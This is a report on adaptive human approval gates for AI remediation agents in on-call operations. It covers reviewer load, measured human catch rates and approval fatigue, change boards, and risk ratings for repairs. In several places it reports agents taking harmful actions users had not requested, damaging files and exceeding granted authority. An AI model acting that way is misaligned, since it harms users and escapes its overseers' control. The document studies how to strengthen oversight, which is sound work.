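# Adaptive Human Approval in Automated Operations: Routing Decisions by On-Call Load and Business Criticality

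## Approval gates, on-call work and the case for adapting to load

Companies that run large online services keep engineers on duty day and night to repair them. Software now does part of this work by reading the alerts, working out a probable cause and proposing a repair. In many installations, it waits for an engineer's approval before acting. Adaptive human approval is a way of deciding when the software should wait, taking into account how busy the engineer is and business criticality, meaning how much the organisation and its customers lose when a service fails.

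### On-call work and its limits

Google's *On-Call*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (SRE), defines being on call as being available for a set period and ready to respond to problems in running systems with appropriate urgency. SRE is Google's name for the discipline of keeping services running. Monitoring software alerts the on-call engineer with a page, usually sent to a phone. *Being On-Call*, an older Google chapter on the same subject, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. The shorter time follows from companies' availability promises. A service that must be up 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so if an engineer takes 15 minutes to reach a laptop during an outage, the service has already exceeded that limit.

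Google defines an incident as a sequence of events and alerts that share one root cause and that the team would discuss in the same postmortem, the review written afterwards. One incident can set off many pages. For most alerts the team keeps a runbook, which Google calls a playbook. It explains how serious the alert is, suggests ways to debug it and lists actions that could limit the damage, such as undoing a recent release or steering traffic away from a failing cluster. Engineers used to maintain these documents by hand. Malesevic and Heiser report in *AI in SRE* that AI agents at Google now revise them continuously and write new ones from past incidents.

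Google estimates that one incident takes an average of 6 hours of work, including finding the root cause, making the repair, writing the postmortem and fixing related bugs. It therefore sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. To stay within that limit, a team needs a median of zero incidents per day, because a component that pages someone every day leaves no room for other failures. Many teams also put two engineers on duty at once. The primary takes the pages, and the secondary picks up pages the primary misses or handles non-urgent work, depending on the team.

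Google illustrates what happens above the limit with a hypothetical team that has a budget of two paging incidents a shift but regularly gets five. Its engineers have time to stop the immediate damage but rarely to fix root causes, so the same faults trigger more pages. Some engineers leave for calmer teams.

Too little load also does harm. Google warns that engineers who rarely deal with live systems become overconfident or underconfident, and that nobody discovers the gaps in their knowledge until an incident. It recommends sizing teams so that everyone is on call at least once or twice a quarter. This advice and the two-incident limit come from the first edition of Google's SRE book (an earlier version of the chapter appeared in October 2015). A completely rewritten edition, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), came out this October. In *AI in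 SRE*, however, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue that as AI takes over routine repairs, preserving manual intervention skills artificially is counterproductive, and that engineers should design the safety limits instead. This disagreement matters for approvals because an engineer who no longer repairs systems by hand may have less to go on when judging someone else's repair.

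### Remediation agents and approval gates

A remediation agent is software, often built on a language model, that proposes or carries out repairs on a running system. Google's agent, AI Operator, responds first when an alert fires. It runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a root cause and selects a repair. If the alert does not clear after the repair, it investigates again. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run on thousands of incidents. Google's scale of autonomy runs from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the system manages the whole incident. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its suggestion before it acts, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone.

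An approval gate decides whether a proposed action runs at once or waits for a person. Sending an action to a person is an escalation, and the escalation rate is the share of proposed actions that are escalated. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The agent may ask for confirmation before every consequential action. It may act first and present the result for inspection. Or it may stop to ask only when it meets a specific risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or low confidence in its own diagnosis.

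A wrong repair often does more harm than no repair, and Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) say this is why most repair pipelines still use manual approval. Their paper, *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, gives two examples, a restart that corrupts data in flight and a rollback that removes healthy capacity just as demand rises. The same command can also be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. Google Cloud makes that point in a walk-through in which an engineer reads the agent's plan for a restart and types his approval, though the company expects to rely less on such checks as confidence in the agents grows.

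Amazon and press reports disagree about how much harm a missing approval did in December 2025, when the AWS tool that customers use to track their spending was interrupted in one region. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the reports behind Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times, as summarized by The Decoder, reported that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them and that the engineers needed no second person's approval. Amazon calls the interruption brief, blames a misconfigured access role and denies that AI caused it, but it responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

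Approval delays repairs. Google gives the agents that gather background on a new alert only about 2 minutes, because starting a repair later does more harm. If a service is allowed 13 minutes of downtime a quarter, a repair that waits 10 minutes in a busy engineer's queue uses up most of that time.

### Fixed gates and adaptive gates

A fixed gate keeps the same threshold whatever the reviewers' load, and most gates on the market appear to work this way. Microsoft's *Run modes*, the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, describes two settings that a team can choose between for each response plan or scheduled task. In Review mode, the agent proposes infrastructure changes and shows Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, it makes the changes and reports them afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for test systems and daily health checks. It also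 suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks and then switching the triggers "you consistently approve" to Autonomous, which is sound advice only if the engineer was reading the proposals.

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) proposes a finer scale based on the same principle. Low-risk actions that are easy to undo, such as retrying a failed task, may run without approval. Medium-risk actions need one approval. High-risk actions, including anything that involves data deletion, always need a person.

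AWS chose the strictest setting. According to AWS's *What's new*, its agent gained the ability to create and modify resources on 25 August 2026. The function is off by default and records which operator approved each action. Takayama (2026) tested it three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* and found that every change needed a fresh approval. In one demonstration, the agent restored a missing network route after he pressed Approve. In another, it could not make the repair because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. The agent will not perform some operations, including deleting resources, even with the operator's approval. By December AWS had renamed the product Ops Agent, and its *Document history* lists new pages on running a repair plan one stage at a time.

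These three designs treat a quiet afternoon the same as a night with two open incidents. An adaptive gate instead changes its threshold with circumstances, which can mean requiring approval for more actions or fewer. At Google, a control layer called Actus checks each action that AI Operator proposes. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the action to an engineer. This produces more requests when production is in trouble, which is also when the engineer on duty is likely to be busiest.

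Dai and colleagues built a gate that accounts for business criticality, confidence in the diagnosis and also on-call load, meaning how much of the duty engineer's time and attention is already taken. It escalates less as load rises. The phrase "bandwidth-aware control layer" comes from their July 2026 paper, where "bandwidth" means the limited attention of the people who answer the requests.

### What the gate trades, in an invented example

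Every approval gate involves a tradeoff between the harmful actions it lets through, the harmless actions it delays, and the reviewer time it uses. Escalating more actions should let fewer harmful ones through, but it will delay more harmless ones and use more reviewer time. The following example illustrates these quantities with invented, round numbers.

A remediation agent proposes 10 actions an hour over a 12-hour shift, mostly for faults too small to page anyone. Of these 120 actions, 6 (5%) are harmful. A careful review takes 10 minutes, and the engineer can spend half of each hour on reviews. Review capacity, the number of actions that reviewers can examine carefully in a given time, is therefore 3 an hour, or 36 a shift. Half of each hour is roughly what Google's figures would leave after one incident, which takes 6 of the 12 hours. A second incident would take the other 6.

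If every action runs immediately, all 6 harmful ones are carried out and the engineer spends no time on reviews. If every action waits for approval, the reviews take 20 hours, but the engineer has only 6. At the end of the shift 84 actions are still waiting. About 80 of them are harmless repairs, and the faults they would fix continue in the meantime. The engineer has time to review 36 actions, which is an escalation rate of 30%. The number of harmful actions among those 36 depends on how the gate picks them. A random choice would include 1.8 on average, while a perfect ranking by risk would include all 6.

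The case for adapting to load starts from the fact that an engineer's free time varies from hour to hour, rather than being a steady half-hour in each. Suppose the engineer has one free hour, enough for 6 reviews, followed by an hour that an incident takes up completely. The agent proposes 20 actions over the two hours. The table compares three gates that choose at random which actions to escalate.

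| Gate | Escalations in the free hour | Escalations in the busy hour | Still waiting after two hours | Actions that run unseen | Harmful actions among those, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive: asks more when the engineer is free, less when busy | 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive: only asks less when the engineer is busy | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0.85 |

The second gate lets through no more harm than the fixed gate and leaves nothing waiting, because it uses the half of the free hour that the fixed gate leaves unused. The third gate just checks less. Yet both adaptive gates escalate less than the fixed gate in the busy hour, so a team can't tell from a falling escalation rate under load which of the two it has. Does adapting to load improve oversight, or only reduce it when people are busy?

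Two assumptions in the table could change the result. The first is that the fixed gate's three waiting requests are safely held. If the busy engineer approves them unread, 17 actions run without a real check and the fixed gate does no better than the third one. The second is that repairs are equally risky in both hours, which is doubtful when one hour contains an incident. If 10% of the busy hour's actions are harmful instead of 5%, the fixed gate lets through 1.05 harmful actions on average and the second gate lets through 1.2, because the second gate has moved all its checking to the less risky hour.

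## What human approvals catch, and how repetition lowers it

In the invented shift above, the engineer rejects every harmful action they review. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer actually rejects. At a catch rate of 14%, about 5 of the shift's 6 harmful actions would still run, even if the gate ranked risk perfectly and the engineer reviewed all 6. A team therefore needs to know its current catch rate before it decides when to ask for approval.

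### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The 14% is close to a measured value. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

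The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a language model checks each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

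The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests is usually called approval fatigue. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and someone who gets through 50 prompts in a session may have been clicking quickly from the start.

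Fatigue accounts for only part of the problem. Even before they had seen many prompts, five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command, a catch rate of 17%. On these figures, a gate that sends reviewers fewer requests might bring the catch rate back from 5% towards 17%, but other safeguards would have to catch the remaining dangerous commands.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity (such as deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged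 sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

### Reading an approval rate

Few teams have run an experiment like this, but most have a log of approvals. In Anthropic's log, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic sees the 97% as a sign that many users click without looking, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

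The approval rate doesn't show which of those two explanations is right. Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful and should be rejected. A reviewer who rejects all of those and 2% of the harmless ones will approve about 97%, and so will a reviewer who misses every harmful proposal and rejects 3% of the harmless ones. A team can tell the two reviewers apart only if it knows which proposals were harmful, and an approval log doesn't record that.

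The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no, but rejecting a plan is often a request for a different version. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put a lot of effort into planning, arguing with the agent over drafts and breaking large tasks into small ones, but then rarely watched it work. Some of the 39% is therefore disagreement about design, and there is little room for that when an agent asks to run one command. People may read more closely when an agent presents its diagnosis and repair together as a plan than when it asks about each command, although neither source tests this on repairs.

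Survey answers still suggest that inattention is common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often do so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For six of the seven types, developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more than other developers did. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, but they are a reason not to assume that careful engineers also review agent actions closely before approving them.

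Approvals fail partly because of what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains.

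All this weakens Microsoft's advice to automate whatever the team has consistently approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a team catches only 14% of harmful proposals, nearly every type of action, including dangerous ones, will look consistently approved.

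### From paid testers to on-call engineers

The 13.6% may understate the catch rate for on-call engineers. The testers worked in someone else's test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. An on-call engineer usually knows the service and has to deal with the outage if a repair goes wrong. The engineer may also see fewer requests. In the invented shift, the limit was 36, which is below the 50 prompts after which the testers did worst. If every action waited for approval, at 10 an hour, the engineer would receive the fiftieth request five hours into the shift.

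Other differences suggest the opposite. The vendor's commands were clearly dangerous, but a harmful repair can look exactly like a good one when the danger lies in the system's state. The engineer may also be reading the request at three in the morning with another incident open. Anthropic's data can't show which set of differences matters more.

The company was also testing a product it sells, and it published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. Auto mode is meant to block irreversible and destructive commands, so it is well suited to catching clearly dangerous ones. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Independent results on operations work are much worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and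 colleagues, 2026) found that three companies' automated checkers, including Anthropic's, approved more than half of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

A low human catch rate also favors the product, but this finding is harder to dismiss because the outcome was a simple count of approvals, done by an outside vendor.

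### Reviewers whose only job is to check

People catch far more when reviewing is their whole task and harmful requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it has built the file from data the user had said to keep private. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

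| Display | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact details of the command | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would bring about | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

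Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two displays contain the same facts, and with 20 people per display, the difference between their results could be due to chance. The better displays also led people to reject a few more harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues therefore report that rate alongside the catch rate, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

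Requests took about twice as long to review with the fullest display as with the plain one. If requests never stopped coming and harmful ones arrived at random, a reviewer with a fixed half-hour would catch slightly more harmful requests with the plain display, because they would get through about twice as many requests overall. Reviewers catch more with the fuller display when the gate sends only as many requests as they have time to read, which is one reason to send fewer requests and show more detail in each.

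But more time and a better display don't guarantee a good check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

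The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, averaging almost nine minutes per task. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more useful. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. An engineer could likewise approve a wrong repair because the diagnosis behind it looked reasonable.

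For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to mean much with so few participants. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from accepting more of the correct ones. They took an average of 230 seconds to find an error with the new display, down from 271 with the old one. But when they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer was higher with the new display, rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

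These participants knew that checking was their job, had about five minutes per answer and could search the web, yet they caught only 54% of the errors. That figure doesn't predict the catch rate for on-call work, because approving a repair in advance differs from judging a web search after the fact. Still, it is unsafe to assume that even an engineer with time to read will catch nearly every error.

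### What change boards achieved

Companies required approvals for changes to live systems long before agents existed. In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Major changes usually went to a change advisory board, a committee that approves or rejects them. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. Of nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA questions how well the boards work as a check and suggests that many of them mainly coordinate the timing of changes.

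That may be right, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish it. If 3.8% of major changes go wrong, a board with perfect foresight would still approve about 96%. Firms told the FCA that major changes fail more often because they are complex and hard to break into smaller parts. Without a board, these changes might have failed even more often, since teams may prepare better or drop weak proposals when they know they'll have to defend them. Nobody finds out whether a rejected change would have failed. The boards that rejected nothing are harder to justify, because their votes stopped no failures, even if having to face a board made teams prepare better.

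Emergency changes are the closest match to on-call repairs, because firms make them quickly, often during an incident, and shorten the usual approval steps. The firms made over 33,000 of them, and on average 1.5% led to a new incident, about the same as for other changes. Lighter approval did no visible harm here, but that is less reassuring if, as the FCA suggests they might, staff take more care in an emergency or don't log a new incident when one is already open.

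DORA, a research programme on software delivery, studied approval across many more organisations in its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), which draws on six years of data from over 31,000 professionals. DORA found no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team is associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. It did find support for the idea that heavy approval slows teams down, so that they release larger batches less often, and that larger batches fail more.

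This is a correlation, and cause and effect could run either way. Organisations often respond to outages by adding approvals, which DORA warns against. If the least stable organisations have the most approvals, approvals could be preventing failures and still show no link with a lower failure rate. Old technology could also cause both the failures and the approval committees. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to add or remove approvals at otherwise similar teams and compare the results.

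DORA's explanation also applies only partly to repairs. A remediation agent doesn't batch its repairs into one large release, so waiting mainly prolongs the fault. DORA's criticism is also specific to distant reviewers. It recommends automated tests and review by peers who understand the change, and warns that treating all changes equally keeps people from concentrating on the risky ones. An on-call engineer is such a peer when judging a repair to their own team's service, but is closer to a distant reviewer when the service belongs to another team.

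### Measuring a team's own catch rate

Measured catch rates range from 5% to 76%, depending on how common harmful requests are, what the reviewer sees and what else the reviewer is doing. No published figure can replace a team's own catch rate, so that rate is the first thing to measure, broken down by how far into the shift each review happens.

A team can roughly estimate the catch rate from old records. Approved repairs that made an incident worse are known misses. Rejected repairs never ran, so a second engineer has to judge, without time pressure, which of them would have done harm. Minor harm from approved repairs may go unnoticed, so this method tends to overestimate the catch rate.

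The team can get a cleaner number from planted proposals, which occasionally show the engineer a repair the team knows to be harmful. These use the vendor's method of changing only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous can run. Choosing the moment at random removes the doubt about the decline Anthropic reported over a session. For each planted proposal, the team should record the decision, the time it took, how many requests the engineer had already answered, how many hours into the shift it came and whether an incident was open. Requests and hours need separate records because the remedy for too many requests is to send fewer, while the remedy for too many hours is to shorten shifts. The team should also track how often engineers reject harmless repairs.

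To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, a team needs about 105 planted proposals early in shifts and another 105 late in them. At one per 12-hour shift around the clock, planting them all takes about three and a half months, so smaller teams may want to pool their results. If the catch rate is low from the first request of the shift, changing the threshold will not help much, and the team should first improve what the prompt shows or change who reviews it. If the rate starts high and falls during the shift, the number and timing of requests are worth adjusting.

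## Rating an action by business criticality, reach, reversibility and uncertainty

If an approval gate sends engineers fewer requests, those requests should be the ones most worth their time. The simplest way to choose them is by where an action runs. For example, env0, which sells tools for managing cloud infrastructure, recommends that changes to production systems always go to a person. This rule is easy to apply, but the importance of a service doesn't determine how risky an action is. Restarting the database behind an internal reporting tool may be riskier than flushing a payment service's cache, even though payments matter far more to the business. The restart may destroy half-finished writes, while the flush discards temporary copies of data that the service can fetch again.

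The gate therefore needs separate ratings for the business criticality of the service and the danger of the action. Dai and colleagues rate the danger in three ways. Blast radius is the share of the system that the action can affect. Reversibility is the probability that someone can undo the action within an acceptable time. Uncertainty is the degree of doubt in the predictions of the agent's models about what the action will do.

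Two repairs, each with a 70% chance of success, illustrate the ratings. `restart_db` has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while `clear_cache` has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. On the 41-service test system, they would affect about 29 and 4 services respectively. An agent that considered only the chance of success would rank them equally. But in the 30% of cases where the repair fails, a cache flush does little harm, while a restart can disrupt most of the system, with a 75% chance that nobody can undo it in time.

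### Estimating the three ratings

To estimate blast radius, Dai and colleagues start from the service dependency graph, a map of which services rely on which. Suppose a checkout service relies equally on two others, and one of them is the database that the agent wants to restart. Checkout's one-step link to the database is then 0.5. If the website relies only on checkout, its two-step link to the database is also 0.5. The method adds up each service's links of up to three steps and converts the total into a probability that the service will be affected. The blast radius is the average over all services:

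`b = (1/N) × Σ_v σ( Σ_k α_k × A^k(v, t) )`

Here N is the number of services, t is the service the action targets, A^k(v, t) is the k-step link from service v to t, α_k is the weight given to links of k steps, and σ is the curve that turns the total into a probability. The weights and the curve are fitted to past actions, using data on which services showed abnormal delays, errors or saturation within 60 seconds of each action. The original fault, rather than the action, may have caused some of these problems, and the data omit damage that takes longer than a minute to appear.

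The formula also depends only on the target service, so restarting a service and flushing its cache would get the same blast radius. Dai and colleagues gave each of their 12 actions its own risk profile, which presumably explains why their examples differ. A team copying the formula would need to add the type of action.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu et al., 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that tries each proposed repair on a small replica of the running services. It counts a service as degraded while its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is up by more than 5 percentage points. It then weights each service by its traffic, so harm to a busy service counts for more. Traffic is only a rough guide to importance, since an important service such as payroll may get few requests.

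*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network operations agent that also checks the current state of the system. Before it changes a device, the agent confirms that spare equipment can take over and that no other work in progress could make any damage worse.

All these methods need an accurate map of calls between services. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may go out of date where services change within minutes. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 700,000 deployments a week at Uber. A map of calls also doesn't show whether a failure will spread. Uber calls a dependency "fail-close" if the calling service fails along with the one it calls, and "fail-open" if the caller carries on. It finds fail-close dependencies by analysing source code and by watching live traffic for callers that consistently return errors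 when another service fails. A blast-radius estimate should give fail-close dependencies most of the weight.

To estimate reversibility, Dai and colleagues train a model on past rollbacks, each labelled by whether it succeeded within a time limit. These records probably contain few of the worst cases, because engineers don't attempt rollbacks they know are impossible. Cai and colleagues assign one value to each type of action, based on 30 recoveries they labelled by hand. Rolling back a configuration gets 0.90, limiting the rate of requests 0.45, shifting traffic 0.30, draining a service 0.20 and restarting it 0.10.

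These numbers don't transfer well between systems. Dai and colleagues give draining connections a reversibility of 0.88 in one example, while Cai and colleagues give draining 0.20. The commands may not be identical, but a team that borrowed either number could badly misjudge how reversible the action is on its own system.

Part of the gap may come from what "undo" means. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' actions, distinguishes restoring data from reversing real-world consequences. For example, a team can restore a database of orders from a backup but can't unsend the emails that went out in the meantime. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that classes each action as reversible or irreversible instead of using probabilities. It runs only reversible actions by itself and must write a reversal script for every action it proposes. An engineer can read and test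 that script, whereas a rating of 0.88 is harder to check.

For uncertainty, Dai and colleagues train five predictors, each on a different random sample of past incidents. Each predictor gives the probabilities that the repair will resolve the incident, partly resolve it, or fail or make it worse. The rating is the average distance between each predictor's probabilities and the mean of all five. It is 0 if all five give the same probabilities, and about 0.68 if three give success a probability of 100% and two give failure a probability of 100%. The rating should rise in situations unlike those in the records, but it doesn't measure danger. If all five predictors give the same probabilities, the rating is 0 even when those include a 40% chance of failure. The predictors can also all make the same mistake because they learn from the same records.

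### How organisations set criticality

Large organisations often sort their services into tiers. Uber has six for production, from T0 (infrastructure and critical applications) and T1 (the services a trip depends on) down to T5 (test versions and everything else). *Service Levels for MOJ Applications*, a standard from the UK's Ministry of Justice, defines five levels by how quickly a service must recover. Mission-critical systems have at most 15 minutes, business-critical ones 4 to 8 hours, and non-critical ones days or weeks. A gate can compare these times with the time an approval takes. A 10-minute wait would use up two-thirds of a mission-critical system's 15 minutes, but only about 4% of a 4-hour limit. *Service Tiering*, from the LSST astronomy project, uses tiers to decide what to fix first when staff can't fix everything, much as an adaptive gate decides which actions get reviewers'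 time.

Availability targets express the same judgment as a percentage, and some teams can tie them to revenue. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue, where raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. If that revenue is annual and arrives evenly, a minute of downtime costs about $1.90.

Published averages are far higher. ITPro's *$600bn lost every year to downtime as organizations battle hidden costs* reports $15,000 a minute for the world's 2,000 largest public companies, citing Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,000 executives in partnership with Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Across 2,000 companies, $600 billion a year is $300 million each, which at that rate is 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks, of downtime. Few companies can be completely down for that long each year, so the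 average presumably includes outages of many separate systems. It can't replace a figure for each service.

Criticality also varies over the day. Google once allowed scheduled outages of its site for managing ad campaigns, because most advertisers used it during business hours. Uber treats a region's failure as a peak event only if the number of users on trips is above 85% of the weekly peak. A gate could scale a service's cost per minute by its current traffic.

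Tier labels go stale because a service can become more important when other services start to rely on it, even if the service itself doesn't change. The Ministry of Justice tells teams to reclassify existing systems at their next major change or upgrade, which could be years away, though it asks for periodic reviews of administrative systems for this reason. Uber found 4,155 fail-close dependencies of more critical services on less critical ones. Teams removed some by changing code, and Bansal and colleagues report that about 200 services moved to a more protected class. A gate can correct for such errors by giving each service the highest tier of any service that would fail if it failed.

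Labels also get inflated. *Aequitas* (Zhang, Kumar et al., 2022) compared the importance of network traffic in Google's data centres with the priority it received. More than half of the least urgent traffic, such as backups, had a higher priority than it needed, while 17.3% of performance-critical traffic did not have the highest priority. After each overload, applications that had suffered often got a higher priority, so more and more traffic moved to higher priorities. With an approval gate, a team that distrusts the agent could gain by overstating its service's importance, while a team that wants fast repairs could gain by understating it.

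### One score or separate limits

A gate can combine the ratings into one score or set a limit on each. Cai and colleagues score a repair as 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r), where B is the repair's blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r is reversibility. Their GuardedAct runs a repair without human approval if the score is at least 0.6. Dai and colleagues use separate limits, and their agent drops any repair that exceeds one of them. If no repair is left, the agent escalates or waits for more evidence.

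Multiplying blast radius by irreversibility gives a single score that distinguishes `restart_db` (0.53) from `clear_cache` (0.002). Dai and colleagues argue that a single score can't do this, but their argument applies to a score that measures only success. In a combined score, however, a good rating on one dimension can make up for a terrible one on another. Under Cai and colleagues' threshold, a repair that nobody can undo still runs if its blast radius is at most 40% of the largest one proposed. GuardedAct's five action types don't include deletion, but an agent with wider powers could permanently delete a small service's data under this rule.

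Dai and colleagues' example of a network fault on a payment service shows how the two designs differ. A standard runbook would restart the service, which could corrupt payments in progress. The restart has a blast radius of 0.52, and its irreversibility of 0.59 is just over the limit of 0.55, so the agent rejects it. The agent drains connections instead, and the incident ends in 52 seconds.

Applied to the same ratings, Cai and colleagues' formula would also stop the restart, but only because no other proposal reaches further. The restart scores 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, so it goes to a person. If the agent had also proposed an action that affected every service, the restart's score would rise to 0.69 and it would run, although nothing about the restart had changed. Dividing by a fixed maximum would make the score consistent, but the restart would then always run.

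Separate limits have problems too. The restart exceeded its limit by only 0.04, so a small error in the rollback model would have let it pass. An action just below every limit passes even if it is worse overall than one slightly above a single limit. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the single-score version made more bad repairs than the separate-limits version, but it also escalated less than half as often, which could explain the difference.

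A single score is easier to adjust. When Cai and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 on a test application, the harm rate fell from 12% to under 2%, and the share of repairs sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. A team can use a single score and still set a hard limit on irreversibility, so that a small blast radius can't offset a permanent loss.

### Expected loss in money

Converting the ratings into money gives a combined score that people outside the team can check. The expected loss from running a repair without human review is the probability of harm, times the cost per minute of the outage, times the minutes to recover. Blast radius affects the cost per minute, because every service that fails adds its own cost. Reversibility affects the recovery time. Suppose a bad database restart takes 30 minutes to fix if the rollback works and 150 if it doesn't. With a reversibility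 of 0.25, the expected recovery time is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 150 = 120 minutes. A cautious team can account for uncertainty, which is not a factor in the product, by assuming a higher probability of harm when the predictors disagree.

The numbers below are invented and based on the assumptions that a reviewer catches half of the harmful repairs, an approval takes 10 minutes, and the existing fault does a tenth as much damage as a full outage.

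| Action | Probability of harm | Cost per minute | Minutes to recover | Expected loss if it runs unseen | Expected saving from review | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache flush, payment service | 2% | $5,000 | 3 | $300 | $150 | $5,000 |
| Database restart, payment service | 20% | $5,000 | 120 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Cache flush, internal tool | 2% | $100 | 3 | $6 | $3 | $100 |
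| Database restart, internal tool | 20% | $100 | 120 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $100 |

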